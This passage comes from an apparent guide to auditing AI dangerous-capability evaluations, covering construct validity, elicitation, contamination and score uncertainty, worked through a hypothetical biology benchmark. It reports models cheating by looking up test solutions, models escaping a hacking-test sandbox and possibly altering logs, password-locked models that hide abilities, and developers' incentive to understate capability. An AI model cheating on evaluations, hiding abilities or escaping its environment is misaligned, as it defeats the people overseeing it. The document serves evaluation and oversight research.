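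3. The 62% reflects the model's ability. The evidence includes an analysis of the 76 wrong answers, a count of refusals, results in another answer format, and signs that the evaluator tried hard to get good answers.
4. A model that scores below 70% gives little practical help. This needs an outside outcome, such as a human uplift study that uses harmless stand-in tasks and models with different scores.
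5. The result holds outside the test. The developer should show that the tested version, tools and safeguards match those that users will have, and that long conversations do not provide help that single questions miss.

The link between the 70% threshold and practical help is probably the weakest, because the questions alone cannot establish it. Comparing the model's score with human scores on the same questions would be cheaper than a laboratory study but less direct. If trained biologists averaged 60%, for example, a model that scored 62% would know as much as they do by this measure, and the developer would have to explain why danger starts only at 70%.

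Showing that a model cannot help a novice through a dangerous task is harder than showing that it can. One clear case of such help would settle that it can, but a developer who claims otherwise has to rule out every important kind of help, including kinds that the test questions don't cover. Gaps in coverage therefore weaken a claim of safety more than a claim of danger.

Small doubts also add up, so an auditor should not approve the whole argument just because each link looks fairly convincing. If each of the five links independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Caban offers a similar rule of thumb for agent benchmarks. If writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, only 42% remains. The inputs in both calculations are only illustrations.

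A developer that is missing evidence for some links in its argument can make a narrower claim. The claim "The model answered 62% of these questions correctly, below the threshold we set" requires little more than a sound test and an honest report. An auditor could accept that claim but, on the same evidence, reject the claim that the model "cannot help with dangerous laboratory work".

### Whether anyone can check validity

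A sceptical auditor might object that validation never ends. Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", and a later study can always overturn the current interpretation. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers followed the advice to quantify construct validity, so it remains unknown for many popular measures. The sceptic might conclude that an auditor with a few weeks and one file will not finish work that psychologists have left unfinished.

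An auditor can judge whether the evidence to date supports a particular claim without finishing the validation of the test, just as auditors of company accounts give opinions without proving that every figure is right. Cronbach and Meehl ask test publishers to state their proposed interpretation, how well supported they think it is, and the evidence and reasoning behind it. An auditor can check whether a report contains all three and whether the evidence fits the claim. Cronbach and Meehl also put the burden of proof on the test. Until the evidence is in, they allow people to use a score as a source of suggestions but not as the basis for a final decision, which would presumably include the decision to release a model.

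In practice, experts can disagree even about whether a paper explicitly defines what it measures. In Bean and colleagues' review, pairs of experts separately coded a sample of 46 papers and agreed on this question only 54% of the time, when tossing coins would give 50%. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper reported human performance, probably because a reader can look for the figure. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a task looked like a plausible test of the construct, but looking plausible is weak evidence that a task measures the construct. Some questions about validity can therefore have checkable answers, but "is the construct defined?" is too vague. "Does the report list the laboratory tasks that the score covers?" would be better, though any such wording would need a trial with real auditors.

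### Principle, procedure and setting

The principle is to ask, as Cronbach and Meehl did in 1955, what supports reading a score as a measure of the ability named in the claim. This question applies to a personality questionnaire, a multiple-choice benchmark and a test of an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

Procedures for supporting a claim about what a test measures include matching items to a list of tasks, comparing scores with an outside outcome, comparing related and unrelated tests, and analysing errors. Not every evaluation needs all of them. A test that consists of the real task, such as fixing actual faults in a company's software, needs less evidence from related tests than a set of questions that stands in for laboratory work. Kearns's statistical model is also a procedure, and a better one could replace it without changing the question of whether the test measures what is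 claimed.

Settings include the number of experts who match items to tasks, the benchmarks chosen for comparison, the number of hidden abilities in a factor analysis, and the 70% threshold. The developer may choose another threshold, but has to give evidence that it marks a real difference in danger.

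## Elicitation: how hard the evaluator tried to draw out the model's ability

Even well-chosen questions can give a misleading score if the evaluator asks them badly. The 62% in the example evaluation may be the best the model can do, or the developer may have stopped after one prompt. To tell which, a reader needs to know how much elicitation the developer did, including the prompts, settings and tools it tried.

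Incentives make this a bigger problem for safety claims than for advertising. A company that wants to show off a model's coding skill will look hard for the setup in which the model performs best, while one that needs a score below 70% to support a safety claim benefits from not looking.

### What changes a score apart from the model

The prompt is the most obvious factor, though it may matter little when a recent model takes a simple test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) reports that one model scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions under different prompts and temperature settings. Chance could explain that spread. Other models are more sensitive to the prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), the best prompt raised average accuracy across six models by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. In *Optimization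 before Evaluation* (2026), models' rankings with tuned prompts agreed only weakly with those under default prompts.

The scaffold matters more once a model works as an agent. It is the software that gives the model tools, prompts it to continue and keeps track of its work. Epoch AI, which runs public benchmarks independently of developers, found that switching scaffolds changed scores on a software repair benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

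The computing resources available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one model on the same command-line tasks under six limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the model began to solve tasks with methods that had previously run out of memory.

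A company that hosts the model can spoil a test without the evaluator noticing. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty or cut-off answers. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three levels of effort gave the same performance. An evaluator could have recorded "high" effort in good faith for a run that did not get it. An auditor should therefore check the logs for how much text the model produced, as well as the settings the evaluator requested.

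Safeguards can lower a score too. In its guidelines, METR (2024), which tests models for dangerous abilities, classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of extra training is likely to remove them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lets evaluators choose whether to test with safeguards on, but expects them to record and justify that choice and describe any attempt to get around the safeguards.

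### Experiments in which the tested model stayed the same

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a plan in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model had three attempts per question. One scaffold let the model alternate between thinking and acting, a second made it write a plan first, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer.

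On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 points, excluding attempts ruined by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on these questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

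An experiment in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) varied the elicitation effort. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffold, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini took the test. When the experimenters raised Opus's reasoning effort from low to extra-high, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 85.6%. Some of this gain may come from skill that Opus built into the scaffold, in which case the score describes the pair more than the smaller model. But a malicious user could combine the same two models, so a claim about danger should still account for the gain.

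Much of the 2026 research concerns how long the model may work, which is a simpler kind of effort. Evaluators usually cap this in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes hacking tests that it ran with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and the models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. An average run cost about $10.

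*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five benchmarks outside hacking. Six models received the same scaffold and a much larger budget than usual, with ten runs per task. The model could keep submitting answers in every run, but it learned whether each one was correct in only half of them. In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement.

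| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
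| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software look small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but measures it from a starting budget of 1 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

The scoring was also generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model could not tell which one. Under that rule, a model that could keep guessing at a multiple-choice question until it was right would always pass. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points when the model learned whether it was right and by 8.3 points when it did not. A user without an answer key would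 be closer to the second situation.

The developer in the example evaluation has to run the experiment on its own benchmark rather than assume that one of these gains applies. Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench both resemble a set of biology questions more than the hacking tasks do, yet letting the model work longer raised one score by about 12 points and the other by almost nothing.

### A procedure for finding a better setup

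AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist for running elicitation experiments. A researcher chooses a baseline setup for comparison, runs a pilot study, then fixes obvious failures and tries techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, giving it tools or picking the best of several answers. AISI wants researchers to report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

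The Network's July 2026 guidance refers readers to this protocol and adds numbers to it. The evaluator first divides the items into three non-overlapping sets.

1. The exploratory set has perhaps two to five items. The evaluator tries these by hand and reads the answers, looking for basic faults such as misunderstood instructions or the wrong answer format.
2. The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the items. The evaluator uses it to compare prompts, levels of reasoning effort and other choices, changing the setup repeatedly and recording what changed, why, and what happened to the score.
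3. The held-out set has the remaining 20–30%. The evaluator does not look at it during tuning, and uses it only to produce the reported score once the setup is final.

Throughout, the evaluator records every setup tried and dropped, along with the reasons for the final choice. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, since the number of items in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total. For example, someone with 10,000 items would not need 7,000 of them for tuning.

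The record of dropped setups matters most when the developer wants a low score. Suppose the developer found a prompt that scored 74% on the tuning set, dropped it and reported another that scored 62%. Without the record, an auditor could not distinguish this developer from one who had never found the better prompt. The auditor would want the original logs, because the developer could leave the 74% run out of a written summary.

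### Why the reported score needs fresh items

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) warned that an evaluator who tunes and tests on the same tasks can overestimate a model's ability. This happens partly through luck. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts that each have a true score of 62%, and chance moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the 20 results will on average be about 5.6 points too high, or nearly 68%. The evaluator will probably pick that prompt, but it will score only about 62% on new questions.

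The evaluator may also fit the setup to particular questions. For example, a prompt that names the enzyme needed for question 43 helps only with that question, whereas a reminder to check units might help with any laboratory calculation. METR similarly allows general facts and advice in the prompt but treats the lack of a hint for one specific task as a real limitation of the model.

Testing a model on the same items used to tune its setup would usually overstate a dangerous ability, which may be a safer error in a biology test than understating it. But METR notes that a setup fitted too closely to the tuning items can also perform worse on new ones. The held-out score would then be too low, and the developer should try a less specialised setup before relying on that score.

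If the developer splits one of the benchmark's 20 groups of related questions between the sets, tuning on one half could reveal what works on the other. Keeping each group in one set avoids this.

### The example evaluation after tuning

Following the procedure, the developer now writes five new questions for exploration, keeps 15 of the groups (150 items) for tuning and holds out the other five (50 items). The original run covered all 200 items, so nobody may study the model's mistakes on the held-out 50 until tuning is over.

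Suppose the developer starts with a short prompt and low reasoning effort. After many trials on the 150 tuning items, the best setup uses high reasoning effort, a calculator and a prompt that explains what each group of questions is about. With this setup, the model answers 114 of the tuning items correctly (76%). The developer then tests the same setup on the 50 held-out items, and the model answers 36 correctly (72%).

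The developer should report the 72% on the 50 held-out items as its tuned result, because the 76% may include luck and overfitting, as may a combined score of 150 out of 200. The developer should also report the original setup's score on the same 50 items, because the held-out groups might happen to be easier than the rest. If the original setup answered 31 of them correctly (62%), the new one answered five more.

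The new score is above the 70% threshold by only one question, and 50 items leave much more uncertainty than 200, so an auditor could not conclude that the model is definitely dangerous. But the developer had claimed that the model was below the threshold, and its best evidence now suggests the model is above it. The 62% score still correctly describes how the model performed with the first setup, but it no longer supports a claim about the model's ability.

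If the developer keeps tuning after seeing the 72%, the 50 items are no longer held out. A new attempt needs new items, and the report should include both results. Otherwise, a developer unhappy with the first result could adjust the setup until the score fell to 68% and describe that as the final run.

### Recording effort is different from making enough of it

A developer can fully document its elicitation effort even if it tried only one prompt. An auditor could then confirm that the record is complete and still have no reason to think that the result shows the model's full ability.

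Standardising the effort means giving every model the same scaffold, budget and prompt. This can help a buyer compare products, although the same setup may suit some models better than others, a conflict discussed later. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory limits that should not affect the results. They report fewer timeouts and errors than before, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the length limit. A standard setup may still be too weak to draw out any model's full ability.

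To show that they tried hard enough, evaluators need evidence that more work would be unlikely to change their conclusion. METR suggests that they apply their method to a reference model whose ability they already know and check whether the score is reasonable. They can also try it on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A method that misses this hidden ability could miss abilities in ordinary models too. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to improve it.

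The evaluator can also leave a safety margin. The original score of 62% was eight points below the threshold, which may not be enough, since changes to the setup in the experiments above moved scores by 0.3 to 28 points. In its 2024 guidelines, METR suggested judging the margin against likely improvements. It presented the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation, but this idea still seems sound.

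### When to stop

A developer can always try another prompt, so it needs a rule for when to stop elicitation. An auditor needs to know whether the developer chose that rule before seeing the results.

The developer can fix a budget of tokens, trials or working days in advance. This is cheap and easy to check. But it cuts off attempts at the hardest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer tend to take models more tokens. AISI estimates that a simulated network attack called The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also used its shorter hacking tasks to estimate the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

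A small token budget can be enough to show that a model has an ability. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest narrow hacking tasks within 2.5 million tokens. More tokens could only have strengthened that finding. If the models had failed at the same budget, AISI could not have told from that result alone whether they lacked the ability or needed more tokens.

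Irregular has suggested choosing the budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, cost per success falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises because the model spends more tokens on attempts that still fail. The budget that minimizes it is sensible for an evaluator with limited money, but an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay more.

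**A plateau in scores.** The developer can keep increasing the budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues define this numerically. If y is the score in percentage points and B is the largest budget tested, the remaining rate of growth is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀(2)

which gives the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when g is below 1. In the example evaluation, one more correct answer out of 200 during the last doubling would add 0.5 points, so g would be 0.5/0.301, or about 1.7. With a single run per item, the score would therefore count as flat only if that doubling added no correct answers at all. Several runs per item would give a finer measure.

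By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, and so were all ten that AISI tested on short hacking tasks. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual budget, but this plateau can mislead because making more attempts still raised the score after longer runs had stopped doing so. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the average success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Their software also ended nearly every HealthBench run because the model kept submitting similar answers.

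METR's 2024 guidelines apply a related rule to the model's mistakes. The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures, then works through the other main causes of failure. The evaluator can stop after dealing with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. This directs effort to where the model fails, though another evaluator might sort the mistakes differently.

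**Parity with a realistic user** means that the developer tries as hard to elicit the model's ability as the people it is worried about would. AISI varies its elicitation according to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different malicious users. For an inexperienced user, it suggests taking prompts from recorded conversations with such people. Parity best fits the claim in the example evaluation, because that claim is about help for a novice.

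However, parity depends on a guess about the user, which can go out of date. A novice can copy a prompt or download a scaffold that an expert has written. Even with AISI's 50-million-token budget, an average run costs about $10, which many individuals can afford. METR also points out that a widely available model will have many users trying different approaches, so matching one typical user would underestimate what the most successful users achieve.

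None of these rules can establish an upper limit on ability. Each one ends a search that covers only some of the possible setups, and a better setup outside that search would overturn the conclusion. Neither the 62% nor the 72% is a ceiling. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim it had reached the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach. It has since found more ability by using larger budgets, but it has not found the limit. A developer can reasonably claim that a named team, with a stated budget and by a stated date, found no setup that scored above 70%. The strength of that claim depends on how good the search was.

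### Principle, procedure and setting

The principle is to ask whether the model could have done better with the kind of effort relevant to the claim. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how it performs in the setup its doctors will use, while a developer claiming that nobody can get dangerous help from the model has to consider much more determined users.

An evaluator can divide the items into exploratory, tuning and held-out sets, record the setups it dropped, plot the score against budget, and ask another team to improve the result. Tuning on one complete benchmark and reporting on another separates the items just as well as splitting a single benchmark. A developer can also combine the stopping rules, for example by spending what a realistic attacker could afford and then checking whether the score has levelled off.

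The 150 and 50 items, the 50-million-token cap, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the cut-off of 1 point per tenfold increase are settings that can change. AISI raised its cap on hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens as models became able to use longer runs. An audit rule that fixed the cap at 2.5 million would already accept evaluations that miss much of what current models can do.

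## Contamination: whether the model had already seen the answers

Contamination usually makes a score too high, unlike weak elicitation, which makes it too low. If the model in the example evaluation had already seen some of the 200 questions, part of its 62% may reflect memory rather than ability in biology.

### How answers reach a model

The most direct route for contamination is the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are freely available on the web. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

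Finding a question in the training data does not show how much it raised the score. To measure this, Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and a hidden fact that determined the right one. Two copies of each model were trained, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest. Because both copies were tested on the same tasks, differences in task difficulty could not explain a gap in accuracy. Training on the facts raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. The effect on a real benchmark could be quite different, because Singh's models had no other way to find the answers and trained on 64 examples for each task.

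A model can also train on near copies, which set the same task in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues found near copies of every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and of 76% of the contest problems in CodeForces. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples each. In one version all the examples were clean, and in another 500 were near copies of questions from half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. The near copies raised scores on the *other* half of MuSR by about 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. A model can therefore gain from learning a benchmark's style of problem without ever seeing the question it has to answer. (For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.)

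Developers can fit a model to a test without training on it. If they submit many versions to a public leaderboard and keep the one that scores best, luck raises the score, just as it does when an evaluator picks the best of 20 prompts. There is less direct evidence for this practice. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on new problems. Either tuning to the leaderboard or leaked questions in the training data would explain this.

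Finally, a model with web access can look up the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents that search the web before answering medical questions. Their main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions on one benchmark of Indian entrance exams. They report that such leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to come from comparing accuracy on all 149 (24.8%) with accuracy on the 77 where the search turned up no benchmark-related sites (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points to its score.

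Even frequent leaks may change a score very little. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Contamination from training could also have contributed to the 97%, since the exam questions have been online for years.

### Detecting contamination

**Text overlap.** Someone who has the training data can search it for text that also appears in the benchmark. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. A match identifies the leaked document, but the search misses reworded copies. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the near copies they had found, the best one removed only 6.5% of the copies for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP.

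Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they search the web for the test items instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used this method on six multiple-choice benchmarks and classified between 1% and 47% of the items as contaminated, depending on the benchmark. Models did much better on the contaminated items in two benchmarks but hardly any better in a third, MMLU. A web search is only a rough substitute for checking the training data, because developers may have skipped a public page or trained on private data.

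**Signs of memorisation.** An evaluator can give the model the start of an item and check whether it completes the text word for word, or measure the probability the model assigns to the exact wording. Another test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the items in their published order than in shuffled orders. If it does, the model has likely seen the published file. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the order test misses reworded items and items that leaked one at a time.

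Tests based on probability need access to the probabilities the model assigns to text, and they are less reliable than early results suggested. Braun cites a study in which they did barely better than chance when the seen and unseen texts came from the same source. Earlier studies had often used older texts as the seen set and newer ones as the unseen set, so a program could tell them apart by topic and style without using the model. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most detectors performed close to chance on some reasoning models the team had deliberately contaminated. A model that recites an obscure question has almost certainly seen it, but it may also have seen questions it doesn't recite.

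**Parallel items.** The evaluator can write new questions that match the published ones and check whether the model does worse on them. Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had people write new problems without help from a language model, discarded those that failed checks, and kept 1,205 that matched the originals in number of steps and size of answer.

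They also checked that the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. People who tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes. Two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, did about equally well on both sets.

The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Parallel items can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure how much exposure affected a model's score, not whether the model was exposed.

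Rewording the published items takes less work than writing new ones, but it can change their difficulty. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared scores on original and reworded items from four benchmarks, using existing results for 47 public models and 74 that researchers had trained under known conditions. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items. After correcting for this, they found an average gap of 18.7 points for models trained on the test items and almost none for models trained only on the official practice questions.

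Comparing scores on original and reworded items failed to detect contamination in models trained on the reworded items, and only new questions exposed it. Singh's results suggest a similar weakness, since exposure to test questions raised scores about as much on paraphrases as on the originals. A small gap between scores on original and reworded items is therefore weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

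Xiao and Cheng also found that the 47 public models ranked almost the same on both versions, with no model moving more than three places. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, although all 47 date from 2024 or earlier. It doesn't help with the example evaluation, where the developer compares one model's score with a fixed threshold.

**Comparison by date.** A model cannot have trained on facts that emerged after its training data ends. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions about facts from before and after each model's cutoff date, so that the model's scores on the two sets can be compared. The comparison depends on the developer stating the cutoff correctly, and the later questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to contamination.

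Comparing older models with newer ones is a worse way to measure contamination, because newer models are more capable as well as more likely to have seen a benchmark. When Xiao and Cheng tried it with 69 models, exposure seemed to raise GSM8K scores under one averaging method and lower them under another. In a second set of 12 models, none was old enough to serve as a clean comparison for nine of the 11 benchmarks.

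### Preventing it

Keeping the items private prevents developers from training on them by accident. But an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues kept some problems in reserve in case the others leaked this way. Private items also make a test harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types and argues that keeping test items private prevents only one of them. For example, the questions in a secret genetics benchmark may be drawn from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers without having seen the benchmark.

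Replacing test items regularly limits how long answers have to spread. The new items need to be as difficult as the old ones for scores to be comparable across versions. They also need to differ in more than names and numbers, or a model that has learned the template will still have an advantage.

Benchmark creators can mark their files with a "canary", a unique string of characters. Developers can then filter any file that contains it out of their training data, and a model that reproduces the string was probably trained on the file. Creators have to add the canary before they publish, and it doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it.

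Blocking web access stops a model from looking up answers, but partial restrictions can fail. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that appears to search selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. It found none of the answers to 100 medical exam questions, but found 78% of the answers on a benchmark whose questions came from PubMed articles.

The evaluator should also remove answers from the test environment, such as later versions of a program that the model has to repair, and read the logs. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST used language models to search its past logs. The center found that models had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of logs on a hacking benchmark and 0.1% on a software repair benchmark.

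Isolation can also break down. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the closed environment of a hacking test and broke into outside systems. According to Angulo and colleagues, investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key. Evaluators need to monitor the environment's boundary separately because an escaped model may be able to alter its own logs.

### NIST's private testing programme

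In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which keeps its test data from developers. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's scores with a measure of uncertainty. Because the same body tests every model on the same data, the scores should be easier to compare than those developers report themselves.

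The programme is still small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, all of which require a model to interpret images. They consist of 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on human genetic variants, and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. AITE started with results from a single example model, and NIST plans to accept very few more tests and models in the first of four phases.

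None of the three tests would support a claim about biological weapons. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, though they say some generalisation may become possible with many more datasets. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can choose not to take part. AITE should prevent training on the test items themselves, but a model may still have trained on similar public images.

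### The 40 questions found online

Suppose an auditor searches the web for the 200 items in the example evaluation and finds 40 of them, with answers, on pages published before the model's training cutoff. The model answered 36 of these 40 items correctly (90%) and 88 of the other 160 (55%).

The auditor can conclude that the model's real score is 55% only if the 40 items are as hard as the rest. They may well be easier, because basic questions appear in more textbooks and on more websites. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have near copies in the training data. If the 40 items are easy enough, the model would have answered 36 correctly without seeing them beforehand.

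Let c be the number of the 40 items that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. If the other 160 items are clean, the corrected score is

(88 + c) / 200

The score stays at 62% if c is 36, falls to 55% if c is 22, and falls to 44% if c is 0, meaning the model would have got all 40 wrong. To estimate c, the auditor could have experts write 40 new questions that match the originals in topic and difficulty. If the model answered 34 of them correctly, the corrected score would be 61%, and leakage would explain very little of the gap between 90% and 55%.

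All of these scores are below the 70% danger threshold. Contamination usually raises a score, so the clean score is probably 62% or lower, and ignoring contamination makes the developer's claim cautious. If a developer instead advertised that the model could answer at least 60% of biology questions, ignoring contamination would work in the developer's favor.

A developer that wants a low score has a reason to exaggerate contamination. After tuning, the model answered 36 of the 50 held-out items correctly (72%), which is above the threshold. If 10 of the 50 items were online and the model had answered nine of them correctly, dropping those 10 would leave 27 out of 40, or 67.5%. The developer could then say the model was safe. An auditor should ask for results on parallel items before accepting this, because dropping easy questions would lower the score even if nothing had leaked.

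Memorised answers can also be dangerous in themselves. Angulo and colleagues count prior access to the answers as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the ability claimed. A model that has memorised a harmful laboratory procedure can still explain it to a novice, so questions about that procedure belong in a measure of what the model knows. They are misleading only in a measure of how well it solves unfamiliar problems.

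### What an outsider can establish

An outside evaluator without the training data can answer some questions about contamination much better than others.

| Question | What the evaluator can establish |
|---|---|
| Could the model have trained on the items? | Whether they are online, and often since when |
| Did it train on them? | Sometimes yes, if it recites a canary or an obscure item; never a firm no |
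| Did it train on near copies or the source documents? | Usually nothing definite |
| Does it do better on published items than on new ones? | Yes, with well-matched parallel items |
| Did it look up answers during the test? | Usually, with complete logs and a secure environment |

An auditor working for the developer can also ask the developer to search the training data and show how it searched. The search would still miss most near copies.

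Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that allows "unknown" as an answer for each type of contamination, as long as the evaluator gives a reason. This lets an auditor separate questions that nobody could answer from checks that the evaluator skipped. When two outside reviewers applied the scheme to model reports and evaluation papers, only 5% of the documents fully described their controls against test items in the training data, and none covered all five types of contamination.

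The finding also needs a date, because the 160 items that the auditor did not find online could appear there before the developer trains its next model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that detection methods look for past contamination and cannot guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean.

### Principle, procedure and setting

The principle is to ask whether the model could have reached its score through access to the answers rather than through the ability it is claimed to have. This applies both when the answers to a multiple-choice test leaked into the training data and when an agent finds a solution on the web.

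Procedures for dealing with contamination include searching for shared text, testing for memorisation, writing parallel items, keeping items private and reading logs. The right choice depends on how the model could have seen the answers. Parallel items can reveal the effect of training on the published questions, but an evaluator has to read an agent's logs to find out whether it looked up the answers.

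Settings in contamination checks include how long a match must be to count as suspicious, the number of parallel items, the cutoff date and the list of blocked websites. OpenAI changed the match length from 13 words to 50 characters but kept the same procedure, and both versions missed most of the near copies that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

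## Uncertainty: how far a score can be trusted

Even if nobody leaked the 200 questions and the developer tuned its model as well as anyone could, a different set of 200 equally good questions would probably have produced a score other than 62%. Evaluators express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. The model in the example evaluation scored eight points below the danger threshold, so whether the score supports the developer's claim depends on the width of the interval.

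### Where the variation comes from

A score depends on which questions the benchmark contains, on random variation between runs, on the grader and on the test setup.

When a program marks the answers against a key, the choice of questions can be the largest source of uncertainty in a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance of an average score on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, into its sources. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent sources add up.) Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 3%.

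Results vary from run to run because models choose their words partly at random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repeated runs to average out. For the median model, even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. But the team used a low temperature, and repetition may help more at higher ones.

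Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to zero to remove this variation. Miller (2024) advises against this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above a half and always wrong otherwise. The total variance stays the same, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs cannot reduce it.

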